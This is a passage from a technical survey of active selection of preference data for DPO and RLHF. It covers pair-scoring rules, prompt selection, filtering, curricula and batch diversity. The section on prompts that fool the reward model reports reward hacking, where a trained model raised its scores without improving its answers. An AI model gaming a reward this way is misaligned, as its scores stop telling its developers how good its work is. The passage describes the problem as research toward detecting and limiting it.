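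They borrow a solution from finance. The Sharpe ratio, which William Sharpe introduced in the 1960s, divides an investment's expected return by its standard deviation, so it rewards high returns and penalizes risk. Let $G_1$ and $G_2$ be the gradients if the first or second response wins, and $p_1$ and $p_2$ the probabilities of those outcomes. The ratio for a pair is

$$\text{SR} = \frac{p_1\|G_1\| + p_2\|G_2\|}{\sqrt{p_1\big(\|G_1\|-\mu\big)^2 + p_2\big(\|G_2\|-\mu\big)^2}}$$

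where $\mu$ is the average size in the numerator. Computing it directly would take two backward passes for every pair. But the two gradients point in exactly opposite directions and differ in size only because of their gradient weights, so $\|G_2\| = \gamma\|G_1\|$ for some number $\gamma$. The size $\|G_1\|$ then cancels. If both outcomes are equally likely, the result is

$$\text{SR} = \frac{1+\gamma}{|1-\gamma|}$$

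Belakaria and colleagues call this version SHARP. A second version, W-SHARP, takes the probabilities of the two outcomes from the implicit rewards.

The cancellation has a consequence that the paper doesn't mention. The number $\gamma$ is $e^{z}$, where $z$ is the first response's implicit reward minus the second's. Write $p$ for the predicted probability that the first response wins. The two ratios are then

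$$\text{SHARP} = \frac{1}{|2p-1|}, \qquad \text{W-SHARP} = \frac{2\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{|2p-1|}$$

SHARP and W-SHARP both rise steadily as $p$ approaches one half. For a predicted margin of 0.3, SHARP is 6.7 and W-SHARP is 6.6, while for a margin of 2.8 they are 1.1 and 0.5. Given the same model and candidates, both rank the pairs from smallest predicted margin to largest, just as the near-tie rule does. The directions and overall sizes of the gradients do not affect the ranking.

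Belakaria and colleagues tested both versions on GPT-2, Pythia with 2.8 billion parameters and Llama-3 with eight billion. They used two existing datasets of human preferences: Anthropic's data on helpfulness and harmlessness, and the Stanford Human Preferences dataset of Reddit posts and comments. After supervised fine-tuning, each training step used the best 64 of 384 candidate pairs. Training stopped after 28,672 pairs, less than 18% of those available.

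GPT-4o compared the models' responses with the datasets' preferred responses, judging each comparison in both orders to reduce the effect of position. Both versions consistently beat DPO without active selection, raising the win rate by up to 5%. They also did about equally well, which the researchers take as a sign that predicting the annotator's choice doesn't necessarily help. A simpler explanation is that, by the algebra, the two versions would choose the same pairs from the same model and candidates.

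The experiment is still evidence for choosing near ties. Yang and colleagues suggested that large margins suit models without earlier preference training, but near ties beat random choice here even though the models had only gone through supervised fine-tuning. The labels also came from people instead of a reward model.

### Assumptions and computation

A DPO gradient combines a weight, which depends on the predicted margin, and a direction, which depends on the two responses. ActiveDPO uses only the direction, the Sharpe-ratio rules use only the weight, and ADPO uses both for a simplified model.

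| Method | What it computes for a pair | Priority for near ties | Main assumption | Work for each candidate response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APO | difference between fixed features | no | reward is linear in the features | forward pass through an encoder |
| ActiveDPO | difference between compressed gradients | no | model behaves like a wide, fully connected network | forward and backward pass |
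| ADPO | difference between last-layer features, weighted by $p(1-p)$ | yes | model is log-linear | forward pass |
| SHARP and W-SHARP | predicted margin | yes | a reliable update is worth more than a large but unlikely one | forward pass through the current and reference models |

The experiments don't show whether the direction adds anything useful to the weight. Lin et al. and Kveton et al. compared their methods with random choice, APO and the large-margin rule, but not with a near-tie rule. Belakaria et al. compared theirs only with ordinary DPO.

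The studies also leave out rules that select pairs with a large quality gap, which worked well for DPO in ActiveUltraFeedback. ActiveDPO could select two poor responses only because the labels don't cover the way they differ, much as infomax did with D and E. ADPO prioritizes predicted ties, so it may also miss pairs with a clear difference in quality. A developer could keep only pairs with a large predicted quality gap and then use gradients to choose among them, but none of these studies tests that combination.

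### The cost of backward passes

ActiveDPO requires a lot of computation to select data. In each round, it computes 3,000 response gradients to choose 50 pairs, while training on those pairs for four passes requires only 400. It also recomputes the gradients of previously labelled pairs in every round because the model changes between rounds.

Even selection without backward passes can be slow. Oh and colleagues found that a cycle of selecting pairs and updating the model took about 20 times as long with Muldrew and colleagues' combined entropy and margin rule as with random selection. Oh and colleagues didn't test a gradient-based rule.

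Lin and colleagues reply that human labels typically cost far more than the extra computation. This argument is reasonable if the annotators are doctors or lawyers, but much weaker if a judge model gives the labels. Their own labels came from a reward model at almost no cost, so their experiments don't test the claim. They also compare the methods using formulas for how computation grows, without giving the running times or prices needed to calculate the price per label at which the method breaks even.

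A developer can avoid the backward passes by using last-layer features, as Kveton and colleagues do, but these features may miss differences that matter only to parameters in earlier layers. Lin and colleagues didn't compare their gradients with last-layer features of the same model, so it isn't clear how much the extra computation helps.

A more recent method avoids them by estimating the size of the gradient. Zhang, Wang and colleagues, in *Data-efficient Online Training for Direct Alignment in LLMs*, score a labelled pair by

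$$\log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) - \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)$$

which needs a forward pass through the current model but not the reference model. They update the reference model often enough that the gradient weight stays close to one half. The gradient of the loss is then approximately $\beta/2$ times the gradient of this score, from which they conclude that a higher score means a larger gradient. That doesn't follow, because the value of a quantity doesn't determine how fast it changes. The score may still be a useful sign that the model disagrees with the label.

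Their complete method used about a third as much computation as training on all the data, with comparable accuracy. But computing the score requires knowing which response was preferred, so it can't be used to choose among unlabelled pairs. Zhang and colleagues use the score to decide which groups of prompts to sample next.

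## Choosing which prompts to label

Most of the rules so far choose between responses and take the prompt as given. Oh and colleagues, for example, drew prompts at random before selecting pairs of responses to each one. But some prompts are poor choices for labeling whichever responses a developer picks. If a model answers a simple sum correctly 16 times out of 16, it will learn nothing about arithmetic from a label on any pair of those responses.

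Preference labels determine only the differences between the scores of responses to the same prompt, so it is safer to choose prompts by comparing the difference between two responses' scores than by comparing the scores themselves. The choice of prompts also determines what the model is trained on, so a rule that favours mathematics will fill the dataset with mathematics even if few users ask about it.

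A developer can score prompts cheaply from their text, but most of the signals below require several sampled responses to each prompt.

### What each signal favours

Suppose a model writes four responses to each of five prompts, and an accurate reward model grades them from 0 to 10:

| Prompt | Grades | Variation in wording | Average | Worst | Best minus worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A poem about the sea | 7, 7, 7, 6 | high | 6.75 | 6 | 1 |
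| A sum the model always gets right | 9, 9, 9, 9 | low | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| A puzzle it solves half the time | 9, 9, 2, 2 | medium | 5.5 | 2 | 7 |
| A pasted fragment with no request | 5, 4, 2, 1 | high | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| A problem far beyond the model | 2, 2, 2, 2 | medium | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The puzzle is probably the best use of a label, because the model can solve it but doesn't do so reliably.

Entropy would instead select the poem and the fragment, since it measures how much the responses vary, not whether some are better than others. It also adds up over tokens, so it favours prompts that call for long responses. This may be why entropy alone did little better than random choice in Muldrew and colleagues' experiments.

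Ranking prompts by the spread of their predicted rewards puts the puzzle first, but it puts the fragment second. Vague prompts can rank high because the model has to guess what is being asked, and some guesses turn out better than others. With a less accurate reward model, a wide spread may also mean only that the scores are erratic.

A high grade for the worst response suggests that the prompt is clear. But selecting prompts this way keeps the sum and the poem, which the model already handles well, and rejects the puzzle.

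If we choose prompts by estimated difficulty, measured here by a low average grade, we first pick the problem that the model can't solve and then the fragment. Gao and colleagues argue that such examples do harm because they exceed the model's capacity.

Uncertainty about the best response depends on earlier labels, so the table can't show it. This uncertainty tends to be high for prompts unlike any that annotators have seen. Such a prompt might belong to an important new subject, or it might be garbled text that no user will ever send again.

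### When random prompts fail

*Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF* proves that choosing prompts at random can fail. The proof uses $N$ prompts with two responses each and a reward that is linear in two features. For every prompt but one, the better response differs from the worse by $(1, 0)$. For the remaining prompt, the difference is $(-\tfrac12, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2})$. The true weights are

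$$\theta^* = \alpha\left(\tfrac12, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right)$$

so the better response leads by $\alpha/2$ on every prompt. A developer who labels far fewer than $N$ random prompts will probably miss the rare one. The labels then contain information only about the first feature, and the best-fitting weights of the same length are $(\alpha, 0)$. These give the rare prompt a lead of $-\alpha/2$, so the model picks the wrong response.

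The proof sets $\alpha = 2\log(N-1)$, which makes annotators almost perfectly consistent. With 1,000 prompts and 50 labels, the failure happens about 90% of the time and lowers reward by 6.9 points. A rule that picks the most uncertain prompt would query the rare prompt by its second label, because a label on any other prompt gives no information about the second feature.

However, the theorem is only about the loss on the worst prompt. The fitted weights are correct for the other 999 prompts, so the average loss is about 0.007 points. The result matters much more to a developer who worries about rare but dangerous requests than to one who wants good responses on average.

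### Picking the prompt and pair with the least-covered features

The paper's own rule, APO, finds the most uncertain pair for each prompt and then picks the prompt whose pair is the most uncertain of all:

$$(x_t, y_t, y'_t) = \arg\max_{x,\,y,\,y'} \|\phi(x,y)-\phi(x,y')\|_{H_t^{-1}}$$

Here $\phi$ gives a response's fixed features, and $H_t$ is an information matrix like the one in Kveton and colleagues' method. The researchers prove that after $T$ labels, the largest loss on any prompt is at most proportional to $d\sqrt{\kappa/T}$, ignoring logarithmic factors and a bound on the weights. In this bound, $d$ is the number of features, and $\kappa$ is the largest value of $1/(p(1-p))$ over the preference probabilities $p$ that the assumptions allow.

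This guarantee is weak when some preferences are very strong. In the example with 1,000 prompts, $\kappa$ is about a million, so $d\sqrt{\kappa/T}$ falls below 6.9 only after about 84,000 labels. The two theorems therefore don't show that APO succeeds where random choice fails, but working through the example does.

The researchers tested a faster version of APO that selects batches, using film reviews. They used GPT-2 features and a pool of 5,000 pairs, and a sentiment classifier provided the preferences. The reward model was more accurate with 250 labels chosen by APO than with 2,000 chosen at random. A language model trained with a reward model from 500 APO labels beat one based on 2,000 randomly chosen labels 60% of the time.

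They found the same 60–40 win rate on Anthropic's dialogues with a two-billion-parameter Gemma model, this time with 2,000 labels for each method. But they had built this pool to contain many near ties. Pairs whose scores differed by less than 1 point made up 56% of it, compared with 43% of the data they started from. They acknowledge that random choice is more likely to do badly in such a pool. They used the same reward model to sort the pairs and to judge the results.

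In both experiments, APO chose from existing response pairs. The results support active over random selection, but the experiments didn't test the full procedure of picking a prompt and then two of its possible responses.

### Picking the prompt with the most uncertain best response

Zhao and Jun credit an earlier paper with being among the first to formalize active learning for RLHF. In it, Mehta, Belakaria and colleagues (2023), in *Sample Efficient Preference Alignment in LLMs via Active Exploration*, choose the prompt for which the quality of the best response is most uncertain. They measure quality by the Borda score, the probability that a response beats a randomly drawn one:

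$$b(x,y) = \mathbb{E}_{y'}\big[P(y \succ y' \mid x)\big]$$

Every response has an upper estimate $\overline{b}$ and a lower estimate $\underline{b}$ of this score. The rule picks

$$x_t = \arg\max_x\Big[\max_y \overline{b}(x,y) - \max_y \underline{b}(x,y)\Big]$$

and queries the response with the highest upper estimate against a random one. Suppose two prompts have two responses each, with these lower and upper estimates:

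| | One response | Other response | Highest upper estimate minus highest lower estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 0.60 to 0.90 | 0.50 to 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Prompt 2 | 0.80 to 0.85 | 0.20 to 0.70 | 0.05 |

Prompt 2 has the most uncertain response, but the rule selects prompt 1 because it ignores uncertainty about a response that can't be the best. Infomax included such uncertainty in the earlier example with responses D and E.

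The theory assumes that the reward and the Borda score are both smooth functions with the same kernel (a formula for similarity), so similar prompts and responses have similar rewards and similar Borda scores. *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF* argues that the two assumptions conflict. If the reward is linear in some features, the Borda score usually isn't, because the logistic function is curved. The paper also criticizes choosing the second response at random, because that response may be so poor that the label reveals little. It reports that APO beat a version of Mehta and colleagues' method on film reviews.

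The clearest evidence that choosing prompts helps comes from a small simulation by Mehta and colleagues. It used ten random reward functions, and each prompt and response was a single number. They compared their full rule with a version that chose the first response the same way but drew prompts at random. After 500 queries, the full rule had the lowest loss on both the median prompt and the worst one.

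For language models, they estimated uncertainty with dropout and sampled the second response from the supervised fine-tuned model, because a random string of tokens would lose every comparison. (As printed, their formula for the standard deviation doesn't subtract the mean, so it would measure how improbable the tokens are. This is presumably a misprint.) They trained three models with up to eight billion parameters, using GPT-4o-mini for labels and GPT-4o as the judge.

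Later in training, their method consistently beat DPO with random prompts and responses, and they report gains of over 13% in some cases. They describe the results as somewhat noisy because their budget allowed few repeated runs. The method chooses both prompts and responses, so the comparison doesn't show how much the choice of prompts contributed.

One of their datasets consists of 217,000 questions from the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, where a correct answer is better than no answer, and a wrong answer is worse. When its answer would have been wrong, the model trained with active selection stayed silent more often than the one trained with random selection, although both rarely did so.

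Another experiment used existing human labels and a related rule based on the implicit reward. The rule did better than choosing prompts whose responses had a high variance in log probability, though the results were again very noisy. This suggests that uncertainty about quality is a better signal than variation in the model's own probabilities. However, the rule adds up uncertainty over tokens, so it may also favour prompts with long responses.

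### Matching prompts to annotators

The value of a query also depends on who labels it. Liu and colleagues describe methods that choose the query and the annotator together. In these methods, annotator $j$ has a reliability $\beta_j$ and prefers $y_1$ with probability

$$p = \sigma\big(\beta_j\,(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))\big)$$

The Fisher information in the label about the difference in reward is therefore $\beta_j^2\,p(1-p)$. If the responses differ by 1 point, an annotator with a reliability of 2 provides about twice as much information as one with a reliability of 1. If they differ by 4 points, the less reliable annotator provides about 13 times as much, because the more reliable one almost never picks the worse response. So a developer who wants to estimate rewards precisely should save the most reliable annotators for close comparisons.

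Most such methods assume that annotators are equally reliable on every subject, which is unlikely if some prompts are about medicine and others about poetry. More recently, Liu and colleagues let reliability vary with the subject and used D-optimal design to choose conversations and annotators jointly.

### Filtering out unclear prompts

Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *R.I.P*, filter prompts after scoring the responses. They assume that an unclear prompt leads to poor responses and to a wide range of quality. Their procedure for DPO is as follows:

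1. Generate 64 responses to each prompt with the model to be trained.
2. Score them with a reward model, and pair the best with the worst.
3. Keep the prompt if its worst response scores above the median for all prompts and is longer than the median, and if the gap between best and worst is below the median.

This reduced 20,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot, to 4,538. These are the results for a Llama model with eight billion parameters:

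| Training prompts | Number | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard | WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 20,000 | 48.4% | 37.9 | 41.5 |
| Those that a judge model considers useful | 4,299 | 45.5% | 42.0 | 43.3 |
| Those that add new topics | 9,952 | 40.1% | 40.4 | 43.4 |
| All, paired with a less extreme losing response | 20,000 | 48.2% | 40.7 | 44.5 |
| Filtered by Yu and colleagues' method | 4,538 | 57.8% | 43.1 | 45.6 |

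The methods in the second and third rows use only the text of the prompts. Filtering by responses beat both by a wide margin on AlpacaEval 2.0, but it beat the judge model by only 1.1 points on Arena-Hard. Filtering without generating responses may therefore be nearly as good for some purposes.

Some of the improvement may come from better losing responses instead of better prompts. Keeping every prompt but replacing the worst response with a less extreme one produced over half of the gain on Arena-Hard and nearly three-quarters on WildBench, but none on AlpacaEval 2.0. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025), a theoretical analysis, supports the AlpacaEval result. It concludes that DPO depends mainly on the quality of the preferred responses, and that the quality of the losing ones isn't always critical.

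The method reduces training but not labeling, because every response needs a score before the filter can run. It also required 1.28 million responses, or 282 for every prompt it kept. In an experiment with human ratings, Yu and colleagues discarded half of about 10,000 prompts, but people had already rated the responses to all of them.

A developer could still save labels by scoring responses with an existing reward model, using the scores to filter the prompts, and paying people to label only those that remain. A smaller model could generate the responses. When the researchers filtered prompts for a 70-billion-parameter model using responses from the 8-billion-parameter one, the larger model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 54.3% to 64.5%, compared with 67.7% when they used its own responses. They didn't test buying labels after filtering.

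The filter also removed virtually all of the potentially unsafe prompts, because refusals are short and get low scores. These prompts, which GPT-4 or a large Llama model had refused at least once to answer, made up about 12% of the original set. Their removal is worrying because a developer who wants a model to refuse harmful requests well needs labels on such prompts, though Yu and colleagues present it as a possible benefit for safety.

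Zhu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Keep the Best, Forget the Rest*, drop the most ambiguous pairs within the DPO loss, again after labelling.

### Rewriting prompts with a wide gap

In *Scalable Reinforcement Post-Training Beyond Static Human Prompts*, Ye, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) prioritize prompts with a wide gap between the best and worst response, whereas Yu and colleagues remove these prompts. Ye and colleagues treat the gap as an estimate of regret, the difference between the reward a model gets and the reward it could get. A wide gap shows that the model can respond well but sometimes doesn't.

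Their method, eva, scores several responses to each prompt, samples prompts with probabilities proportional to the gap, and has a language model rewrite them into new, often harder ones. The researchers started with 10,000 UltraFeedback prompts and a nine-billion-parameter Gemma model that had already gone through a round of DPO. They compared several ways of choosing the prompts to rewrite:

| Prompts given priority | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
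|---|---|---|
| None (no further training) | 51.6% | 55.0% |
| Random | 57.5% | 53.4% |
| High variance in reward | 54.8% | 54.6% |
| High average reward | 58.5% | 55.0% |
| Low average reward | 56.7% | 55.0% |
| Small gap | 52.3% | 53.8% |
| Wide gap | 60.1% | 55.4% |

Rewriting randomly chosen prompts produced 5.9 of the 8.5 points gained on Arena-Hard, and choosing prompts by the gap added the other 2.6. On AlpacaEval 2.0, the complete method barely improved on the starting model. On Arena-Hard, prioritizing difficult prompts, those with a low average reward, did slightly worse than choosing prompts at random.

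Variance and the gap both measure the spread of rewards, so they should rank prompts similarly, yet their results differ by 5.3 points. Variance grows with the square of the spread, so sampling by variance concentrates on fewer prompts, which may have hurt its result. The difference could also be due to chance, since the comparison includes no margins of error.

A reward model scored all the responses, so eva reduces the need for human-written prompts, not for labels. In the same setting, training on 10,000 additional UltraFeedback prompts reached 59.8% on Arena-Hard, about the same as training on the rewritten prompts.

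The two papers may disagree about wide gaps because their prompts differ. WildChat contains raw user messages, and Yu and colleagues' judge models rated 23% of them as very low quality. A wide gap there could often mean the model had to guess what the user wanted. UltraFeedback is a curated collection, so a wide gap is more likely to mean the task is difficult but possible. Yu and colleagues also measured the gap between the best and worst of 64 responses, and Xiao and colleagues found that such extreme pairs can be bad for DPO. Neither paper tests its rule on the other's prompts.

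More recent work on generating tasks does not use preference labels. *Survive or Collapse* (2026) studies a system in which one model writes a program and an input, and another predicts the output. Running the program gives the correct answer, and a filter determines whether the task enters the training data. This approach works only for tasks with answers that a program can check.

### Prompts that fool the reward model

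In *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025) at ByteDance report that adding five million prompts to an existing set of one million did not improve the trained model. Their reward model scored each response against a reference from 0 to 1, where 0.5 meant equally good. About 90% of the new prompts got scores above 0.5.

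The researchers read the high-scoring responses and found that many were worse than the references. The language model had learned patterns that raised its score without improving the response, a problem known as reward hacking. Hacking was more common and more severe at higher scores. They therefore kept only the 10% of new prompts with the lowest scores, after adjusting for differences between subjects. To save computation, they selected the prompts with a model of about 25 billion parameters and reused the selection for one of about 150 billion. This selection and a change in the order of training together raised the overall score on one of their test sets by 1.1 points.

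Shen and colleagues use this selection to choose which prompts the language model trains on, and they collect no new preference labels. A developer choosing prompts to label might want the discarded prompts instead, because the reward model is confidently wrong on many of them and labels could correct it. Shen and colleagues don't test this.

### Curricula

A curriculum is the order in which a model is trained on examples. Curry-DPO, a method from 2024, trains on pairs from easy to hard, where easy pairs have a wide gap in quality. A successor from 2025 orders pairs by both the difficulty of the prompt and the gap between the responses. A simple request with one good and one bad response would come early, and a close comparison on a hard problem would come late.

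This kind of ordering doesn't save labels, because the developer needs to know each pair's gap before deciding where to put it. A curriculum that trains on 9,000 pairs in three stages of 3,000 needs all 9,000 labels before it starts. With active selection, the developer would buy the labels in three batches and use the updated model to choose each new batch. If the model stopped improving after 6,000 labels, the developer could avoid buying the last 3,000.

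A fixed order also requires difficulty to be a stable property of the data. Gao and colleagues provide some support for this, since their models learned preference examples in a consistent order across training runs.

Shen and colleagues order prompts by how hard they are to cheat on, starting with the hardest. They begin with coding problems, whose answers they check by running tests, then add mathematics and finally everything else. They aim to make as much progress as possible before reward hacking begins and the model's responses become too similar.

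A rule that selects prompts based on the model's progress can create an unplanned curriculum. Over three rounds of eva, the average complexity of the prompts, as rated by a Gemini model, rose from 2.9 to 4.0 out of 5, and the share of mathematics and coding prompts grew. But the order of the prompts may have contributed little to the results. When Ye and colleagues trained a model from scratch on the original and rewritten prompts together, it scored 59.8% on Arena-Hard, compared with 60.1% when the rewritten prompts came second.

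## Keeping a batch of queries diverse

A developer who picked one query at a time could learn from each label before choosing the next, but this is rarely practical because retraining after every label takes too long and keeps annotators waiting. Most developers send queries in batches, such as the batches of 128 in Muldrew and colleagues' experiments, and see the labels only after choosing the whole batch. A model that is uncertain about one query is usually uncertain about near-copies of it too, so they all get high scores and the top of the ranking can fill up with versions of one question.

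The matrix $V$, which records the directions that labelled pairs already cover, can show the effect in numbers. Suppose $V$ starts as the identity matrix and the budget allows two of these three pairs. The score is the squared norm, $g^\top V^{-1} g$:

| Pair | Gradient difference | Score at the start | Score after adding pair 1 to V |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1.00 | already picked |
| 2 | (0.95, 0.1) | 0.91 | 0.46 |
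| 3 | (0, 0.8) | 0.64 | 0.64 |

A simple ranking by score selects pairs 1 and 2, whose responses differ in almost the same way. If the developer instead adds pair 1 to $V$ before choosing the second pair, pair 2's score falls by half and pair 3 has the highest remaining score. The determinant of $V$ is 2.92 with pairs 1 and 2 and 3.28 with pairs 1 and 3, so the region of plausible parameters is about 6% smaller with the second batch.

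This correction doesn't have to wait for the annotator, because $V$ depends on which pairs are in the batch and not on the answers.

### Updating the scores within a batch

After each pick, the squared norm of every remaining pair changes by a simple formula. If pair $a$ joins the batch, the new value for pair $b$ is

$$\|g_b\|^2_{V^{-1}} - \frac{\big(g_b^\top V^{-1} g_a\big)^2}{1+\|g_a\|^2_{V^{-1}}}$$

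For pair 2, this is 0.91 − 0.95²/2, or 0.46. The subtraction is large if the two pairs point the same way and zero if they are at right angles. Lin and colleagues update $V$ this way for each batch of 50 pairs. They keep the language model and its gradients fixed until the batch is complete, so the updates add little computation beyond that needed for the gradients.

This method is greedy, meaning it makes the best choice at each step without reconsidering earlier ones. Comparing every possible batch is infeasible, since there are more than $10^{200}$ ways to choose 128 queries from 2,048. The greedy method needs only about 250,000 scores.

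*Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which compares sequences of actions instead of texts, also uses the determinant to decide when to ask for labels. The method collects pairs until the determinant has grown by a fixed factor, then greedily picks the most informative ones, so several annotators can answer in parallel.

With an ensemble, a developer can account for overlap through joint predictions. Kirsch, van Amersfoort and Gal (2019), in *BatchBALD*, started from an older rule called BALD, which measures how much a label would reveal about which of the plausible models is right:

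$$I = H\Big(\frac{1}{K}\sum_k p_k\Big) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_k H(p_k)$$

Here $p_k$ is the probability that head $k$ gives to one answer, and $H$ is the entropy of a yes-or-no outcome with that probability.

Suppose half the heads give response A a 90% chance of winning and the other half give it 10%. One label then provides 0.53 bits of information about which half is right. BALD would score two copies of this query at 1.06 bits, more than the 1 bit needed to settle the question. BatchBALD computes the information in both labels together, which is 0.74 bits, so the second label adds only 0.21. A different query would add 0.28 bits if half the heads gave one response an 80% chance and half gave it 20%, with this split independent of the first. BatchBALD would therefore choose the different query second, even though its individual score is about half that of the copy.

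Kirsch and colleagues tested this on images of handwritten digits. In one experiment, they included every training image three times with slight random noise and chose batches of ten. BALD did worse than random choice, while BatchBALD still did well. On the ordinary dataset, BatchBALD needed a median of 200 labels to reach 95% accuracy, and BALD needed 250.

They also proved that the greedy method finds a batch with at least 63% of the information in the best possible one. However, ten yes-or-no labels have 1,024 possible combinations, and each further label doubles that number, so for larger batches the method has to estimate the information from a sample of combinations.

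Repeating a query is less wasteful when labels are noisy, because a second label helps to check the first. If half the heads give one response a 90% chance of being preferred and the other half give it 10%, a second label on the same query provides 40% as much information as the first. The figure rises to 76% for a 75–25 split and 96% for 60–40. Preference labels are much noisier than labels on digits, so results from image classification probably exaggerate the harm that a few near-copies do to a preference dataset. The harm still grows with the number of copies, since all of them together can't provide more than 1 bit.

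This may also be why BatchBALD sometimes picks similar queries. *Big Batch Bayesian Active Learning by Considering Predictive Probabilities* (2025) shows BatchBALD doing this on a simple classification problem with noisy labels, treats it as a fault, and proposes a method that directly penalizes similar choices.

### Spreading queries by similarity

A determinantal point process is a formula that favours sets of items that are both good and different. It builds a matrix from a quality score $q_i$ for each query and a similarity $S_{ij}$ between each two queries:

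$$L_{ij} = q_i\,S_{ij}\,q_j$$

The value of a batch is the determinant of the submatrix of this matrix for the batch's queries. For two queries, this is $q_1^2 q_2^2 (1 - S_{12}^2)$. A candidate with a similarity of 0.99 to the first query needs about seven times the quality of a candidate with a similarity of 0.1 to be chosen over it. An exact copy makes the determinant zero, whatever its quality. *Diversity-Aware Active Learning Builds Materials Datasets for Current and Future Objectives* (2026) describes a practical method, which is to keep the highest-scoring candidates and then repeatedly add to the batch the one that most increases the logarithm of the determinant.

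Clustering does not require estimating how informative a label would be. A developer converts each prompt or query into an embedding (a list of numbers that represents a text), divides the embeddings into groups and takes one or more queries from each group. Another method, greedy k-center, repeatedly takes the candidate farthest from those already chosen. *Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization* (2026) combines the two by running greedy k-center within each cluster. These methods depend on the quality of the embeddings, which may separate texts by language or layout when the annotators care about accuracy.

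A limit on the number of queries per topic is simpler still. It stops one topic, such as mathematics, from filling a batch, but ten versions of the same mathematics question can still use up the limit for that topic.

The remedy that takes the least computation is to rank only a random part of the pool. If a rule takes the best of 16 randomly drawn queries each time, as Gleave and Irving did, about 90% of its picks come from the top 13% of the pool. Taking the top 320 of 92,858 queries would instead draw every pick from the top 0.3%, where near-copies are much more likely to cluster. Many experiments use random subsampling without presenting it as a diversity method. For example, all the methods that *CoAct* (2026) compares draw a sample from the pool before choosing what to label.

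| Method | What it needs | Cost of choosing | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updating V after each pick | a gradient or feature difference for each pair | low once the gradients or features exist | can favour pairs with an obvious answer |
| BatchBALD | an ensemble | high for large batches | relies on sampling beyond a few queries |
| Determinantal point process | a quality score and a similarity measure | comparing shortlisted queries with one another | depends on the similarity measure |
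| Clustering or k-center | embeddings | one embedding per candidate, then distances | may select irrelevant oddities |
| Limits per topic | a topic for each prompt | very low | allows repeats within a topic |
| Random subsampling | nothing | less than ranking the whole pool | may leave out the best queries |

### Selecting for the entropy of the prompts

The main study of redundancy in preference data is *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models*, in which Melo, Tigas and colleagues (2024) concluded that a simple uncertainty rule picks redundant queries. They used the same 92,858 human-labelled pairs of summaries on which Gleave and Irving's uncertainty rules had failed. The pairs come from only about 14,000 Reddit posts, an average of six to seven pairs per post. If the model is uncertain about summaries of one post, several of that post's pairs can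 reach the top of the ranking together.

Their method, BAL-PM, adds a second term to the uncertainty score. Write $u$ for the epistemic uncertainty about a query, $X$ for the prompts selected so far and $\hat H$ for an estimate of entropy. The method looks for queries with a high value of

$$u(x,y_1,y_2) + \beta\,\hat H\big(X \cup \{x\}\big)$$

This entropy measures how widely the selected prompts are spread over the language model's features, unlike the entropy that Muldrew and colleagues used to rank prompts. A new prompt increases it most if its features are far from those of the prompts already selected. The constant $\beta$ sets the weight of this term.

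Melo and colleagues choose 320 queries per batch:

1. Estimate the uncertainty about every unlabelled query with an ensemble.
2. Pick a query for its uncertainty and its contribution to the entropy.
3. Add its prompt to the selected set, update the entropy estimates and pick again until the batch is full.
4. Reveal the human labels and retrain the ensemble.

Because step 3 needs no labels, the method can avoid redundancy within a batch even though the uncertainty estimates don't change until the next round. The language model under the ensemble is frozen and needs to process each text only once, which made it feasible to use base models with 7, 70 and 140 billion parameters.

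BAL-PM needed 33% fewer labels than random sampling to predict human preferences between summaries of Reddit posts equally well. On summaries of CNN and *Daily Mail* articles, which were not part of the training pool, it needed 68% fewer. The larger saving on news articles suggests that broad coverage is more useful when a reward model has to judge unfamiliar text. BAL-PM also did better than earlier selection rules that combine uncertainty with randomness.

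The labels came from people, so this is better evidence than most studies in the field provide. But the savings are relative to random sampling, so they combine the effects of uncertainty and diversity. They also partly reflect an unusual pool, with multiple pairs per post. If every post had the same number of pairs, 14,000 randomly chosen labels would cover only about two-thirds of the posts. A developer could cover all of them by allowing one query per post, without computing entropy. Most selection loops that generate their own responses already label one pair per prompt, so they have less redundancy to remove.

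It's also unclear how much redundancy explains Gleave and Irving's failure, because their random subsampling should already have reduced repetition.

Melo and colleagues tested how well the resulting models predict preferences, and left for future work whether those models help train a better language model.

### Fisher information and batch size

In *Reviving The Classics*, Shen, Sun and Ton (2025) tested whether one criterion could make a batch both diverse and informative. Their rule, D-opt, uses the same kind of information matrix as Kveton and colleagues' method for DPO, but takes features from the last hidden layer of a reward model. A second version, past-aware D-opt, also counts information from earlier batches.

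They compared these two rules with random choice and five others:

- picking the predictions closest to 50%
- picking the largest predicted margins
- maximizing the determinant of the feature differences without considering predictions
- choosing a small set that approximates training on the full data (a coreset)
- BatchBALD.

The prompts came from Anthropic's datasets on helpfulness and harmlessness, and three models with 2 to 8 billion parameters wrote ten responses to each. The reward model was a small network on fixed embeddings, and a public reward model provided the labels. Each round offered 20,000 candidate pairs from 500 random prompts. For evaluation, the trained reward models ranked 500 responses to each of 2,000 new prompts.

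Both versions of D-opt ranked responses better than the alternatives and gave more stable results over five random seeds. The paper plots these results but doesn't state how many labels the rules saved. The public reward model also served as the standard for judging the results, so the experiments don't show how well the rules would work with human preferences.

With batches of 125 to 1,000 labels, both versions of D-opt worked better when the batches were smaller. The other rules showed no clear trend. Retraining the small network on 10,000 labels takes only a few minutes, so Shen, Sun and Ton recommend small batches and frequent retraining. This advice is harder to follow when each update means retraining an entire language model.

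Their shortcut for choosing a batch may be another reason small batches helped. They compute how much the determinant for the whole candidate pool depends on each pair, then take the pairs with the highest values, without updating the matrix after each pick. This favours directions that are rare in the pool, but it doesn't stop two copies of a rare pair from entering the same batch.

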